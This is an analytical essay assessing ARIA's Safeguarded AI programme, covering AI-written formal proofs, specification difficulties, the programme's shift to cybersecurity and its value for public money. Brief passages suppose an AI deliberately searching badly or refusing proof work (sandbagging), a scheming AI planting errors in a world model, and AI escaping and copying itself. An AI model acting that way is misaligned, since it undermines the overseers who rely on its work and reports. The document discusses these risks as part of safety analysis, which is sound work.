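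The argument is stronger against the AI that writes the models, proofs and controllers, because whoever has such an AI can also run it without a gatekeeper. A recipe for AI that provably follows any specification would also work for a malicious one, and Dalrymple warned that his programme's machine-learning strand, if it succeeded, would substantially help people misuse AI. He wanted that work done in secret, under strict rules about what could leave the building. Frontier companies now sell models that can do much of that work, and their customers can run them without a gatekeeper, which takes less effort than adding one.

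### Proofs have become cheap

Andrew Dickson doubted that AI would make guaranteed safe AI practical in time. He accepted that AI would probably help with theorem proving, but said many of the greatest challenges came earlier, in modelling and specification. If solving those took a superintelligence, he wrote in a passage Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the help would come too late. Ammann answered that AI seemed ready to solve large parts of the problem. She noted that automated provers had gone from solving 26% of a standard set of formal mathematics problems to 63% within a year.

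Proving software correct used to take an enormous amount of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying CompCert, a C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, and verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. AI first took over the individual steps. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, describes a stage at which Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert as "project manager" to guide it through the whole job.

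By October 2026, AI was doing this work on a larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Smith (2026) reports the same result in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

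The proven properties are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. But a library that never crashes can still be useless. An image library that turned every photograph black would pass, and so would an encryption library that didn't encrypt anything. The proofs also don't cover code that the test programs never call, or programs that run several threads at once.

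They also hold for a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, while most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a machine-checked proof about the complete run of an x86 program under Linux, which it believes to be the first of its kind (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Its engineers combined frontier models with expert guidance.

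Both projects verify compiled programs, the form in which computers run them. Engineers can therefore optimise a program first and prove things about it afterwards, without having to trust the compiler. This means ordinary software can carry a proof with almost no loss of performance, but nobody has shown the same for a neural network that controls a grid.

Comparing these figures with seL4's 20 person-years can mislead, because seL4's engineers proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, a much stronger property than not crashing. Proof length is also a poor guide, since Claude's proofs came to about 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the length of seL4's proof of the stronger result. Only the checker has to process the very long proofs that AI evidently writes, but their length supports Ammann's claim that proof software built for human users will need redesigning.

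The Anthropic project could skip the steps that Dickson thought hardest or share them across programs, which matters more for his argument than the project's size. One model of a processor and operating system served all 239 test programs. The specification took little work, because every programmer agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and the tests already existed. A model of Britain's electricity grid, by contrast, would serve one grid, though engineers elsewhere could reuse parts of it.

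A rough calculation connects this with Dalrymple's threshold of 14 years. Suppose that 20 of the 30 years of research that people expected in 2024 were for proofs, and 10 were for models and specifications. If AI makes proving 100 times faster, the total falls to about 10 years, well below the threshold. But if proofs accounted for only 10 of the 30 years, the total falls to about 20, and even faster proving can't bring it below 14.

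### Have models and specifications sped up as much?

There is much less evidence about models of the physical world. Ammann's main example was WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes a computer program to describe how its surroundings behave, but it worked in small simulated environments. She also suggested that AI could search the scientific literature for hypotheses and propose changes to a model that experts are writing. These are plausible uses for today's AI systems, which are far better at coding than those of early 2025. But Ammann doesn't want to automate modelling completely, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then put an error in the world model that every proof relies on. Software can check a proof too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, but people have to audit the world model, so it can't usefully grow faster than they can review it.

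People who sell verification see the same shift. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that checks software for clients. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent. With a couple of short prompts, Cherny had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news, but add that it doesn't answer whether the code is correct. They think that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their company has an obvious interest in saying that experts are still necessary, although it also sells the proofs that they describe as becoming easier to produce.

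Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research gives the fullest treatment of the specification problem in an article that Ammann lists as further reading in the revised thesis. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) begins with a request to remove the duplicates from a list such as 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI could write a program for either reading and prove it correct, but the proof would not help a user who meant the other one.

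Lahiri therefore wants AI to turn what people mean into specifications that a computer can check, and to measure how good those specifications are. A good specification accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. One way to test this is to alter a correct answer in several ways and count how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3.

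| Wrong answer | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| An empty list | accepts it | rejects it |
| 2 | accepts it | rejects it |
| 2, 3, 5 | rejects it | rejects it |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects it | rejects it |

GPT-4's version caught half of these mistakes. It did not require the result to contain *all* the common elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Automated testing found this gap, which the experts had missed, along with several other errors in their labels. This is encouraging for ARIA because it shows that software can help people audit a specification, one of the aims of the tooling strand.

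Lahiri reports other results that are promising but small. A system called TiCoder shows users a few examples on which candidate programs disagree and lets them choose the results they want. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. In another experiment, specifications written by language models caught one in eight real bugs from large Java projects. That rate is useful for a low-effort check but would be a poor basis for a guarantee. Some of this research used models of GPT-4's generation, and newer ones would probably do better.

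Better models don't remove the main obstacle. As Lahiri states, only the user can settle whether a specification is right, because what the user wants isn't written down anywhere else. TiCoder makes good use of the user's attention by checking only doubtful cases with them, but it works on short functions, where a developer can see at a glance whether an answer is right. A grid has millions of users, who may want different things, and showing one of them two lists of numbers can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

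Dickson was right about where the difficulty would lie, but his fear that help would come too late now seems overstated for software. AI has made many useful proofs practical without superintelligence, and it is starting to help with specifications. Published results don't yet show a comparable gain for physical systems.

### Who would pay for a proof?

Even if proofs become cheap, people still have to adopt the verified systems. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification isn't more widespread: the tools may not exist, using them is costly, and people may not adopt the verified code. Old languages such as COBOL, for example, can lack an exact mathematical definition of what a program means. AI is reducing the cost, and working on compiled programs may make some of the missing tools unnecessary. Anthropic's project also made adoption easier,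 because Claude verified libraries that people already use, so nobody has to switch to a new product. But a certified grid controller would be a new product, and the operator would have to replace or retrain much of what it already has.

Steve Omohundro believes buyers will eventually have little choice but to use verified systems. Replying to Hatfield-Dodds in the discussion under Ammann's post, he said that stronger AI will exploit systems that have no proofs. Tegmark gave the reasoning in his talk, arguing that ordinary safeguards only try to prevent harm, which isn't enough against a superintelligent opponent. He said the harm has to be impossible, and that a proof remains valid however clever the opponent is.

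This is a serious argument in software. If a program has 100 unknown flaws and the defenders' AI has a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds them all is only 37%, and an attacker needs just one. Ammann similarly argues that AI that looks for bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Such a proof becomes more valuable as attacking AI improves, even if the verified program does nothing that its rivals can't.

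Omohundro's reply is less convincing as an answer to Hatfield-Dodds, who was talking mainly about tasks that only learned systems do well. If nobody can write a verified program that diagnoses patients as accurately as a neural network, a hospital can only refuse to use the network or accept the risk, whatever the network's weaknesses. A proof also doesn't protect a system against attacks on anything outside the model the proof relies on. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field and believes that AI has brought it into the mainstream, but he is not reassured to hear that a system has been verified, because verified systems still have bugs.

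Before the first attack, an operator may buy a cheaper controller even when the certified one would be better for the country, because the operator bears only some of the cost of a failure and most of it falls on the people who lose power. Economists call this an externality, and the usual remedy is regulation. Tegmark would go furthest, by making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as American law forbids the sale of drugs whose side effects nobody has measured. Ammann, more cautiously, wants developers to have to demonstrate that their systems are safe once those systems pass some level of risk or capability.

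Under Tegmark's rule, certified AI would have to compete only with other certified AI, not with unconstrained systems. But if one government adopted the rule alone, its rivals could still choose the mainstream path, as in the game Dalrymple described. That government would also have to forgo the most general AI wherever nobody can yet write the specification, which Dalrymple guessed could be most of the economy.

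## How does its progress compare with what it published?

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, so about 70% of its time had passed by December 2026. ARIA has reported none of the three demonstrations that Dalrymple promised in 2024, and it has stopped the work that was meant to produce two of them. It published new aims in May 2026 but did not choose the teams for the most prominent one, cybersecurity, until the second half of that year.

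| Year | Published aim | Shown by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A modelling tool that experts who are not mathematicians can use | Teams are building tools, but ARIA has reported no trial with such experts | Dalrymple; Ammann |
| 2024 | A learned controller with proven limits on risk that beats uncertified ones in simulation | Nothing; ARIA cancelled the strand in November 2025 | Dalrymple; ARIA |
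| 2024 | A safeguarded system that a real organisation keeps in production | Nothing; ARIA dropped the funding round that was meant to lead there | Dalrymple; ARIA |
| 2024 | A proof of concept in one domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds | Groundwork only, including models of drug supply chains | Dalrymple; ARIA |
| 2024 | A single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages | Papers on parts of the theory; the definition was still an aim in May 2026 | ARIA; Ammann |
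| 2026 | An open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents produce verified work | Fully funded by May 2026 and in development | Ammann |
| 2026 | Verified components in systems that matter to society, starting with cybersecurity | Eight projects chosen, no results reported | Ammann; ARIA |
| 2026 | Ways for a small human team to steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents | No results reported | Ammann |
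| 2026 | Specifications that the people affected would endorse, and institutions able to act on proofs | No results reported | Ammann |
| 2026 | Wider use of the toolkit by others after the programme | Nobody can judge this before 2028 | Ammann |

Some of the 2024 aims survive in a different form. The dissertation-length definition has become a "reference definition", which is to come with a library of results about how models and guarantees combine. The economic target is about the same. Dalrymple wanted a domain where full deployment would have a net present value of billions of pounds, while Ammann asks for benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At a discount rate of 5%, £200m a year forever is worth £4bn today. The main loss is the requirement that an AI should run something physical better than its present operators do, with a proven limit on the harm it might cause.

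ARIA has published few deadlines for the programme, so outsiders can compare its progress with its aims but not with a schedule. Neither version of the thesis gives a date for any aim except the end of the programme itself. The dates in ARIA's funding notices are mostly for applicants, such as when a call closes, when they will hear back and how long they have to write a proposal. Having few deadlines suits research whose course nobody can predict, and Ammann says she will keep recalibrating what counts as ambitious.

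### How ARIA changed course

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. It had planned to give £18m to one non-profit organisation. Dalrymple wanted the organisation to be in Britain, with world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board to decide what it could safely release. In the first phase, ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Dalrymple had wondered in 2024 whether Britain had, or could attract, strong enough candidates.

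By November 2025, applications for the main award were about to close. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, showed the same trend. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple hadn't realised they could stop that late, but he quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, when they called him.

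That was a quick decision about nearly a third of the programme's budget, and the reason given for it applies much better to some of the strand's work than to the rest. In the later revision of his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple set the strand four objectives: adapting AI to help experts write world models, making AI reason coherently about their contents, verifying that a given plan was safe, and training high-performing, independently certifiable controllers, each with a simpler backup. Companies have since supplied much of the proof-writing without ARIA, at least for software. They had a commercial reason to, since better reasoning and better code sell. It is much less clear who would train certified grid controllers and compare them fairly with uncertified ones if ARIA didn't.

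In early 2026 ARIA cancelled the applications strand's second funding round, in which a few full teams would have built safeguarded systems for areas such as grids and supply chains. It made cybersecurity the strand's main focus instead. Teams from the first round could finish their projects as scheduled, and ARIA said it was considering extensions for a small number that had made exceptional progress.

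ARIA explained that the strand was meant to show customers a way of using AI that carried far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might not openly sell AI with serious potential for both good and harm, in which case a gatekeeper could have been the way for society to get the benefits. ARIA admitted that frontier AI had advanced faster than it projected, "falsifying the hypothesis". Anyone who wants the general-purpose service can now buy it.

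The admission doesn't fully explain the decision. A grid operator needs as much assurance about a controller as it did before, even though chatbots are now on sale. The failed hypothesis does undermine the larger hope that gatekeepers would limit how people use dangerous AI. ARIA's other reason, that the need for reliable tools is most urgent in cybersecurity, is stronger. AI that is good at attacking software makes defending software urgent now, while few operators are yet waiting to put a frontier model in charge of a grid.

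ARIA then announced that Ammann would succeed Dalrymple as director. The tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives did not change, and ARIA named cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The revised thesis followed in May 2026. Ammann said the direction had changed because of the speed of AI progress and because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was becoming less likely.

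The second of these removes much of the original plan. Dalrymple's game between two rivals was about reaching such an agreement, and in 2024 he had added proposals for joint workshops, long research visits and shared working groups with other countries. He also wanted the machine-learning institution to exchange safety information with its foreign counterparts, but that institution will no longer be created. Ammann hopes instead to make society harder to damage, which has the advantage that one country can start alone.

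The first cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*, a notice for applicants. It offered £2.5m to £3.5m to each "blue team", which would build and verify a component, and £2m to £3m to a "red team" that would attack the results. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written from within ARIA, put the funding at £20m. It also asked whether AI-assisted proof was ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs, when organisations checked their software for date errors before the year 2000.

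ARIA has since awarded £22m to eight projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, and include both hardware and software. Dalrymple's favourite idea in November 2025 had been narrower, a verified firewall for the connections between parts of the power, water and air-traffic systems. Many of these connections used to run over dedicated wires but now cross the open internet.

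According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a second, rolling call followed, with a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for its next batch. Teams work in eight-week sprints. Even a team that had started the day the first call closed would fit only nine full sprints into the programme, and one that starts in January 2027 will fit six. Given how long seL4 took, the schedule makes sense only if AI does most of the proving, which is the hypothesis ARIA wants to test.

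The money is harder to follow than the dates.

| What ARIA announced | Sum |
|---|---|
| Software teams for the tooling strand | £14.2m |
| Social scientists for the tooling strand | £3.4m |
| First round of the applications strand | £5.4m |
| The machine-learning budget, moved to tooling | £18m |
| Eight cybersecurity projects | £22m |
| Total | £63m |

The first figure comes from Innovate UK Business Connect, the second from a notice on the government's Find a Tender procurement service, and the third from ARIA's earlier funding page. Together the five figures come to more than the programme's £59m, before counting any of the 22 theory projects. This may be because a call's budget is a maximum and ARIA spent less, or because some of the £18m went to work that the tooling calls had already advertised. These announcements don't show how much ARIA has spent on each strand.

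### What the money has produced

ARIA's published progress is mostly in funding teams and building tools, rather than in getting people to use the tools or testing whether they work.

The theory teams have produced papers, including one by Capucci and Myers on a method for combining safety certificates. Each of them leads a separate project on ARIA's list, so the paper meets Dalrymple's own standard that participants should build on each other's work. But all the teams were also meant to produce a single definition together, and in May 2026 Ammann still wrote of it as something the programme aimed to deliver. Its absence matters more than a missing paper would, because the rest of the tooling is supposed to implement it.

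The software teams, of which ARIA expected to fund three to six, had to start without it. Ammann has given the clearest description so far of the toolkit they should build. It centres on a database for models, specifications and proofs. Current proof software mostly stores these as text files, which suits people, but she expects AI agents to produce proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far and to work on them in parallel.

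In Ammann's design, the database uses the meaning of each entry to detect conflicts between changes. For example, one agent might raise a battery's capacity in a model of the grid while another tightens the limit on how fast any battery may discharge. Software that compares text would merge these changes because they are on different lines, even if the larger battery now breaks the new limit. Ammann's database would reject the merge and report the broken limit. It could also reject any theorem without a valid proof, so every stored theorem would be true, provided that the proof checker and its axioms are sound. Each agent would work on its own copy and record its dead ends so that others needn't repeat them.

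This design is sensible and would be useful even to people who doubt the rest of the programme. But in May 2026 Ammann presented it as ARIA's "current thinking", and the thesis contains no measurements of a working version, such as how many agents it can serve or how much faster they finish a proof with it than with existing tools.

CatColab is easier to inspect. It comes from the Topos Institute, an applied category theory organisation, which describes it as a collaborative environment for formal, interoperable, conceptual modelling. This is close to the first promise of 2024, a tool that would let a grid engineer and an epidemiologist each write a model and then join them. Ammann includes CatColab in her further reading, but that list mixes the programme's own results with background from elsewhere, and she doesn't say that CatColab meets the promise. Showing that it does would require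 testing whether experts who know no category theory can use it to write a correct model and notice the mistakes in someone else's.

Dalrymple did plan a test of this sort, in which users from every part of the programme would review the interfaces. The change of course has left fewer of those users, because the machine-learning team was never formed and the teams working on supply chains and similar problems are finishing. The new cybersecurity teams are likely to include specialists in formal methods, who can judge whether the tools are good but not whether an epidemiologist could manage to use them.

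The nine first-round application teams are the best evidence of the programme's contact with the outside world. Two were led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA features one team that studies drug supply chains. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of its processes, and picked out the most promising uses. They are now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

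That is roughly what ARIA paid for. The round was meant to find out what users need, collect data and set up benchmarks, and Dalrymple expected teams to draft their models by hand because the programme's own tools wouldn't be ready. A team could therefore do everything asked of it without running a gatekeeper. Eighty interviews can show that a company would like an AI to schedule its shipments and what it fears might go wrong, but not that a proof about the schedule would hold in a real warehouse.

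In its announcements, ARIA doesn't discuss how the two cancellations interact. Application teams were to build the benchmarks for scoring the machine-learning strand's controllers. ARIA cancelled the controllers first and the second round of applications a few months later. Any benchmarks from the first round may still be useful to others, but the programme no longer has a strand dedicated to producing systems to test on them.

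The cybersecurity work has a better evaluation design than the work it replaced. ARIA asks each blue team to state its threat model and assumptions, back the key security properties with machine-checked proofs, and submit the system to a central red team. A successful attack can show that one of the assumptions behind a proof is wrong, which the proof itself can't test. The red team will therefore provide some evidence of how often reality departs from the model, and that evidence is still missing for grids. A failure to break in would show much less, as Dalrymple's own criticism of red-teaming implies.

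This design doesn't compare the work needed with and without AI. ARIA's hypothesis is that AI makes high-assurance security practical at scale, and a verified component that survives attack would show only that the component is good. To show that AI helped, the teams would also need to record how much work people did and estimate how much the same proof would have taken without AI. The published figures for seL4 and CompCert provide a rough baseline, though not for the same kind of component.

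### Good management or abandonment?

One can read this as a well-run programme responding to events. Dalrymple's forecast of AI progress was too low, and he said so. Before committing the money, ARIA cancelled an £18m award that he expected to be poor value. It published its reasons, marked the strand "cancelled" on its page and kept the original thesis online beside the new one. If ARIA had kept to its original plan, it would have been easier to hold to its promises but probably less useful.

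There is also a rationale for the new plan. In the revised thesis, Ammann says that verification can advance in scope or in scale. Scope is the kind of system that people can model, from simple programs to machines that depend on physics and chance. Scale is how close the verified result comes to real use, from toy examples to software that survives maintenance and attack. The 2024 plan put scope first, with power grids and epidemics, while the 2026 plan starts with software, where scope is modest, and aims for scale. Since nobody had a verified grid controller to deploy, people may well learn more about adoption by 2027 from a working component in an Android phone than from another model of a grid.

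On the other reading, ARIA has dropped the programme's claim while keeping its name. This is easiest to see by returning to the three sceptics Dalrymple set out to answer.

| What the sceptic said in 2024 | What a success in cybersecurity would say to them |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Little, because specifying what a program must do is a much older and easier problem |
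| Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | Almost nothing, because no project has to train such an AI |
| Nobody would use such systems | Something, if a large company adopts verified components and keeps them |

The last sceptic's objection holds up least well, but even there the system in use would be ordinary software that AI helped to verify. The original claim was about AI itself making decisions in the physical world under a proven limit on harm. The cybersecurity projects could all succeed without adding any support for that claim.

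Few outsiders have published comments on the change itself. Most of the existing comments are earlier and concern guaranteed safe AI in general, but some fit ARIA's later choices well. In the 2025 discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that most of the proposals were in their infancy, or wouldn't work without AI so good that the plan would no longer matter. But the commenter thought enough could be saved to be worthwhile, and singled out the part about securing software. ARIA reached much the same position the following year. Someone with that view would see the new focus as good judgement about which part of the idea was ready.

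Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software, but he doesn't think this is really an AI safety agenda. If he is right, ARIA has moved its applications money from AI safety to something else worth having. The commenter who thought secure software and AI safety inseparable argued that the leading AI companies are nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so even a well-behaved AI could end up working for someone else. This is a good argument for some verified software, such as software that guards the models or confines an AI agent, but a weaker one for verified software in general. At least one of the eight projects is about confinement.

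The word "quiet" in "quiet abandonment" is unfair, because ARIA announced each step and the revised thesis opens with what the first one had set out to do. But the revised thesis doesn't specify which of the 2024 demonstrations are postponed and which are dropped, so a reader who knows only that document could think the programme had always aimed for a verified operating-system component. "Abandonment" is closer to the truth, at least until 2027. Ammann still wants to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and she asks whether progress will justify another applications call that year. A call in 2027 would leave its teams only months, so a certified controller that outperforms its rivals would almost certainly have to come from someone else or from a later programme.

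The new plan's eight projects also risk duplicating what companies will do anyway. ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand because, it argued in November 2025, companies were about to supply the same abilities. Anthropic and Zellic have since verified compiled software without ARIA's help, though their proofs cover narrow properties and nobody has announced that a red team spent weeks attacking the results. Unless the eight projects go clearly beyond this, to properties such as keeping one user's data from another user, the same argument will apply to them.

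### "Vaporware" and an unpickable lock

Early in 2025, when the programme was well under a year old, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", meaning a product that a company advertises but never ships. He said that detailed papers and posts didn't persuade him and that he would love to see a demonstration project, and he ended with the Royal Society's motto, *Nullius in verba* (roughly, "take nobody's word for it").

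The commenter who called this unfair to such a new idea knew of no researcher in the field who had promised a significant project in 2024. Several researchers thought they should do conceptual work first and wait for AI to get better at coding and formal mathematics. The commenter conceded there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but thought the case was hardly comparable to *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game notorious for its delays.

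Nearly two years later, the plan to wait for better AI looks shrewd. AI can now write enormous proofs, and anyone who had hired people in 2024 to write them by hand would have wasted much of the money. But the programme can no longer be excused for being new, and the results are mixed on the commenter's own test, which was to look at what ARIA and others were funding. "Vaporware" no longer describes AI-assisted software verification. The word is still harsh but defensible for a gatekeeper that holds a frontier AI to a proven limit on physical harm, because ARIA has shown designs, theory and models for one but no working example.

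In 2024 *Provably Safe AI* listed projects that would advance the field, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", since a lock is small and familiar but its proof has to cover metal, springs and a clever opponent. He predicted that nobody would try to make one, or that the attempt would fail because of the design, the manufacturing or a successful lockpicker, and he offered to bet up to $10,000 on it. Steve Omohundro declined, saying that he wasn't into betting and was arguing only that such projects should happen, but another supporter of the approach accepted.

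They settled the terms in public:

| Outcome | Who wins |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 there is no formally verified design for a lock that can't be mechanically picked, or nobody has made at least three matching copies | Hatfield-Dodds |
| The locks exist, and someone picks one | Hatfield-Dodds |
| The locks exist, and by the end of 2027 experts have made credible attempts and failed | The supporter |
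| It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no expert seriously tried to pick them | Neither; each gives half the stake to charity |

The design has to allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lockpickers may study it beforehand, so that the lock can't rely on secrecy. The team that runs LessWrong will settle disputes. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against the supporter's $1,000. Leaving aside the charity clause, the bet therefore made sense for him only if he was more than 91% sure of winning, while the supporter needed to be only about 9% sure.

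Even the bet itself was hard to specify. One reader asked whether using an ingenious device that no locksmith would recognise counts as picking, and suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked about an electronic key that finds the right shape by feel. A third argued that the bettors shouldn't define "pick" in advance, because finding a solid definition was a large part of the challenge, and that an arbiter should judge whatever definition the proof used. Grid operators can expect to spend a long time defining "harm" if it is this hard to define what it means to defeat a lock.

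The supporter later said their estimate of success had fallen below 10%, roughly the break-even point. They had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to begin within six months, but none had. They did not concede, because they were unsure how much AI alone might speed up progress. The first deadline is 31 December 2026, and there is no record of a verified design or a settlement in the discussion.

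Hatfield-Dodds will probably win the bet, but that would be little evidence about ARIA, which never undertook to build a lock. He also wins if nobody tries, which would be evidence that few people work on proofs for physical objects, not that such proofs are impossible. A bet on the certified controller would have been a better test of ARIA's programme.

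## Is it a sensible use of public money?

ARIA is spending £59m of public money on a programme that has given up much of its original aim and whose founder has moved on. ARIA expects many of its programmes to fail, so failure alone wouldn't prove that it had wasted the money. The better test is whether the programme's chance of success, multiplied by the difference ARIA itself would make, justified the spending.

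### Paying for work that will probably fail

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* says its board must ensure that the agency pursues ambitious research "with a high tolerance to failure". By March 2026 ARIA had 15 programmes. If each had an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough, most would fail, but the chance of at least one success would be 79%. *Amid funding discord* (Grove, 2026) reports Ilan Gur's argument that a single breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the investment. Safeguarded AI's budget is ordinary by ARIA's standards. It costs about 7% of the £800m that the government gave the agency for its first five years, and ARIA's programmes on geoengineering and brain technology cost £57m and £69m.

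This reasoning supports having an agency like ARIA, but it could be used to excuse any failed programme. To choose between programmes, ARIA asks whether the work could change people's view of what is possible, whether it could bring very large returns, and whether it would be likely to happen without ARIA. In 2024 there was a good case that Safeguarded AI met the last criterion, since by Dalrymple's account few people were working on such guarantees. However, nobody appears to have counted the other funders. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* said in early 2025 that "ARIA and others" were already paying for many projects.

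Kolly and Segerie gave an early verdict on feasibility in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of a larger plan that Dalrymple had drawn up before he joined ARIA. Under the plan, AI systems close to human-level generality would help people build a detailed simulation of the world, and engineers would train and verify an AI inside it. They wrote that the plan was impossible at the time and might become possible only with the help of such systems. The major AI companies would also have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. They called the plan "crazy", but thought an unorthodox approach was better than no strategy. They quoted Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, who doubted that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out but credited him with a plan that might be feasible if they did.

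This was a friendly verdict, because Dalrymple proofread the essay and wrote much of its annex. "Better than nothing" is also a low standard when other strategies exist. Kolly and Segerie themselves thought OpenAI's plan at the time, to have AI help with alignment research, might be more realistic. Dalrymple believed the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which cost billions. ARIA's £59m could never have paid for the full plan, but it could pay for research into whether parts of it work.

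On that view, ARIA should have tested the most doubtful parts early. Steven Chu, who set up the American energy agency ARPA-E, told Grove he wanted teams to start with whatever would end the project if it failed. Otherwise, he said, researchers tend to choose work that is sure to earn a good progress report. A sceptic commenting on Kolly and Segerie's essay similarly complained that most of the technical work on Dalrymple's agenda had gone into mathematical foundations, when small prototypes could have tested the main assumptions. The sceptic expected the prototypes to fail and thought that was a reason to build them sooner.

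One of the essay's two authors later came to share this worry. The 2023 roadmap had included a toy version of the video game *Super Mario*, in which an AI would plan for the worst case among possibilities that had not been assigned probabilities. About two years later, in a comment on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, the author knew of no public version and called the lack of prototypes the main obstacle to recommending such agendas to policymakers. A toy game would have cost a tiny part of the programme's £59m. It would have proved little about power grids, but a failure could have warned ARIA before it funded 22 theory projects.

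### Several unlike safeguards

Nora Ammann's main argument for funding guaranteed safe AI is that society needs an "anytime" portfolio of safeguards, with the best feasible ones ready at each stage of AI progress, since nobody knows when they will be needed. She intends guaranteed safe AI for the stage when AI can help people cause large-scale harm, or can escape and copy itself, but can't yet discover new physics by thought and simulation alone. As she understood it in 2025, the leading companies had no concrete plan for that stage beyond working one out in time, or pausing if they couldn't.

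Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees with more of this than his reputation suggests. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he called a portfolio approach "really valuable in such a new field" and counted verification as an important part of it. He and Ammann would both fund some verification, but they disagree about how much to expect from it and therefore about how large its share should be.

The case for a variety of safeguards is stronger than it may look. Suppose a government's main safeguard fails 10% of the time and the government can afford one more.

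| Added safeguard | How often it fails overall | How often it fails when the main one has failed | How often both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the main one | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Unlike the main one | 30% | 30% | 3% |

The dissimilar safeguard is three times as likely to fail, but it gives better protection because it doesn't share the main safeguard's weaknesses. The commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI and regards it as one imperfect layer among several reasoned similarly. They compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese and asked how quickly a portfolio can add slices and how uncorrelated their holes are.

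Proof checking plausibly fails in different ways from other safeguards. Developers who test an AI judge its behaviour, which it may be able to fake, whereas a false proof fails the check whatever the AI intended. But some failures could still affect both. In the revised thesis, Ammann acknowledges that the help she can get from AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. An AI that can't get a false proof past the checker could still refuse to look for a true one, or deliberately search badly. If alignment failed in that way, ARIA's safeguard might not be built by the time people needed it.

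### What would success have to be worth?

Ammann wants applications that would bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Suppose success is worth £300m a year for ten years, or £3bn in all. The programme's £59m would then break even with about a 2% chance of success, which even a firm sceptic might grant.

That calculation credits ARIA with the whole benefit. If a share *s* of it would have come anyway, the chance of success has to be at least

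*p* = 59 / (3,000 × (1 − *s*))

with the sums in millions of pounds.

| Share that would have come without ARIA | What ARIA adds if it succeeds | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | £3bn | 2% |
| Half | £1.5bn | 4% |
| Nine-tenths | £300m | 20% |
| 98% | £60m | 98% |

The test is harder to pass if the benefits come later. If they begin five years after ARIA spends the money, a 5% annual discount rate raises the 2% to about 3% and the 20% to about 31%.

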